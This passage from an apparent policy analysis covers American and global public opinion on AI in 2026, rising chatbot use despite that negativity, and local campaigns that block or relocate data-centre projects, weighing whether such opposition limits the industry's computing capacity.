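The prediction about orders and laws cannot be tested yet because the school moratoriums in New York and Los Angeles are only three months old. Opponents of data centres, however, seem to have reached the conclusion that the school record suggests, which is that restrictions last longer when they are harder to repeal. Alhambra, a city of 80,000 near Los Angeles, already had a ban, and 83 percent of voters chose to make it harder to repeal. In Ohio, ten cities and villages put restrictions into their charters, which a later council generally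 cannot amend without another public vote.

### What people say about AI and how much they use it

Americans give negative answers to almost every poll question about AI. AP's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports an October poll, conducted with the research centre NORC, in which 64 percent said AI was developing too fast. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys because he distrusted any single wording, and found more people negative than positive in all of them. In the Pew survey, 52 percent were more concerned than excited, 9 percent were more excited than concerned, and 37 percent chose a middle answer. Roser also reports a Quinnipiac poll of September 2026 in which 73 percent were somewhat or very concerned that AI could threaten human survival.

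The polling company Ipsos surveyed 32 countries for *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* and found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI, and people in Europe and North America more nervous. The prediction tests above rely almost entirely on evidence from the United States, so they probably overstate how much people elsewhere will resist AI. TechSpot reports organized opposition to data centres in Europe, Australia and South Africa, but gives no comparable figures.

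More than a billion people now use AI, including people who say they dislike it. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found, across three polls of Americans between April and November 2025, that the share who never used AI in everyday life fell from 51 to 38 percent, while the share who used it daily rose from 14 to 21 percent. Daily use at work rose from 15 to 23 percent. By 2026 about one in four adults used a chatbot every day, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), and more of them expected AI to affect society badly than well.

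AI's users and its critics overlap a good deal. Among 1,330 Americans whom the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) grouped by AI use, heavy users leaned negative by 34 to 23 percent and light users by 47 to 15. Gallup found a similar pattern across countries. People in rich countries with many daily users tended to worry more about the future, which Gallup calls the "Paradox of the Worried West" (Gault, 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*).

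A person can find a chatbot useful for writing emails and still think that chatbots are bad for schools, jobs or democracy, so there may be no real paradox. Someone who dislikes a chatbot can also close it, much as most of Korea's pupils ignored the AI textbooks. The prediction that no campaign would remove a leading chatbot from adults was therefore a safe one. Anger builds up over things people cannot opt out of, like a classroom program or a power bill. Mills Rodrigo sees the school moratoriums, the data-centre fights and the discontent in surveys of office workers as parts of one grassroots opposition to AI. The attitudes may well be shared, but only in the school and data-centre disputes could people appeal to an official with the power to refuse.

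### Whether dislike has slowed AI or moved it

There is no sign that dislike has slowed the deployment of software that adults choose, since use kept rising while opinion worsened. Opposition to data centres seems to have delayed and moved projects more than it has slowed construction overall. The projects that Heatmap Pro counted as cancelled in 2025, a record year, would have needed at least 4.7 gigawatts, about 4 percent of the 106 gigawatts that BloombergNEF expects American data centres to need by 2035. A developer refused in one county can often apply in the next, as some did in Exponent's review. Local wins against Summit were limited in the same way, since the one in Cheshire had no effect in Wellington.

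Relocation still has costs. A second site may be further from a power line, and a developer who expects refusals may pay for its own power plant. TechSpot notes that such gas plants also attract opposition. Residents may also get better terms, such as rules that make a developer pay for grid upgrades. These would count as concessions rather than wins, like the grades that the International Baccalaureate raised, but they would address voters' most common complaint.

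Observers disagree about where this opposition will lead. TechSpot describes local opposition as a growing constraint on how fast technology companies can add computing capacity, and quotes Miquel Vila, Data Center Watch's lead analyst, as saying that new groups are still emerging. The November votes support that view at the local level, though little capacity has been lost so far. Nick Penniman, who founded the political reform group Issue One, expects the political conflict to grow. He said in the Newsweek discussion that "we're just seeing the beginning of AI driving election cycles" and compared the backlash with the long conflict over the Industrial Revolution. He did not predict that the backlash would restrain the industry, and he expects AI companies to court both parties to keep regulation light.

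Mustafa Suleyman makes the fullest argument that use and competition will overcome resistance, comparing AI with electricity and other general-purpose technologies. Buchanan's 1 percent figure supports a narrower claim, that politicians have little to fear from most voters on AI. Mamo takes a position between the two camps. He heard plenty of anger about change but warned against treating local refusals as a national mandate, because some regions want the investment.

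Both camps could be right, because Suleyman's argument is about whether people adopt AI and TechSpot's is about how fast companies can build the data centres to run it. In 2026 Americans were using AI more while also voting against data centres. The two views conflict only if opposition leaves the industry short of computing capacity. Refusals by towns can't limit capacity much while other towns accept, but a statewide pause could, particularly in Texas or Georgia. Hinojosa campaigned on a pledge to halt approvals until the Texas legislature passed restrictions. Local opponents have not yet had to hold out against a state government that needs the tax revenue, or against a president who praises data centres.
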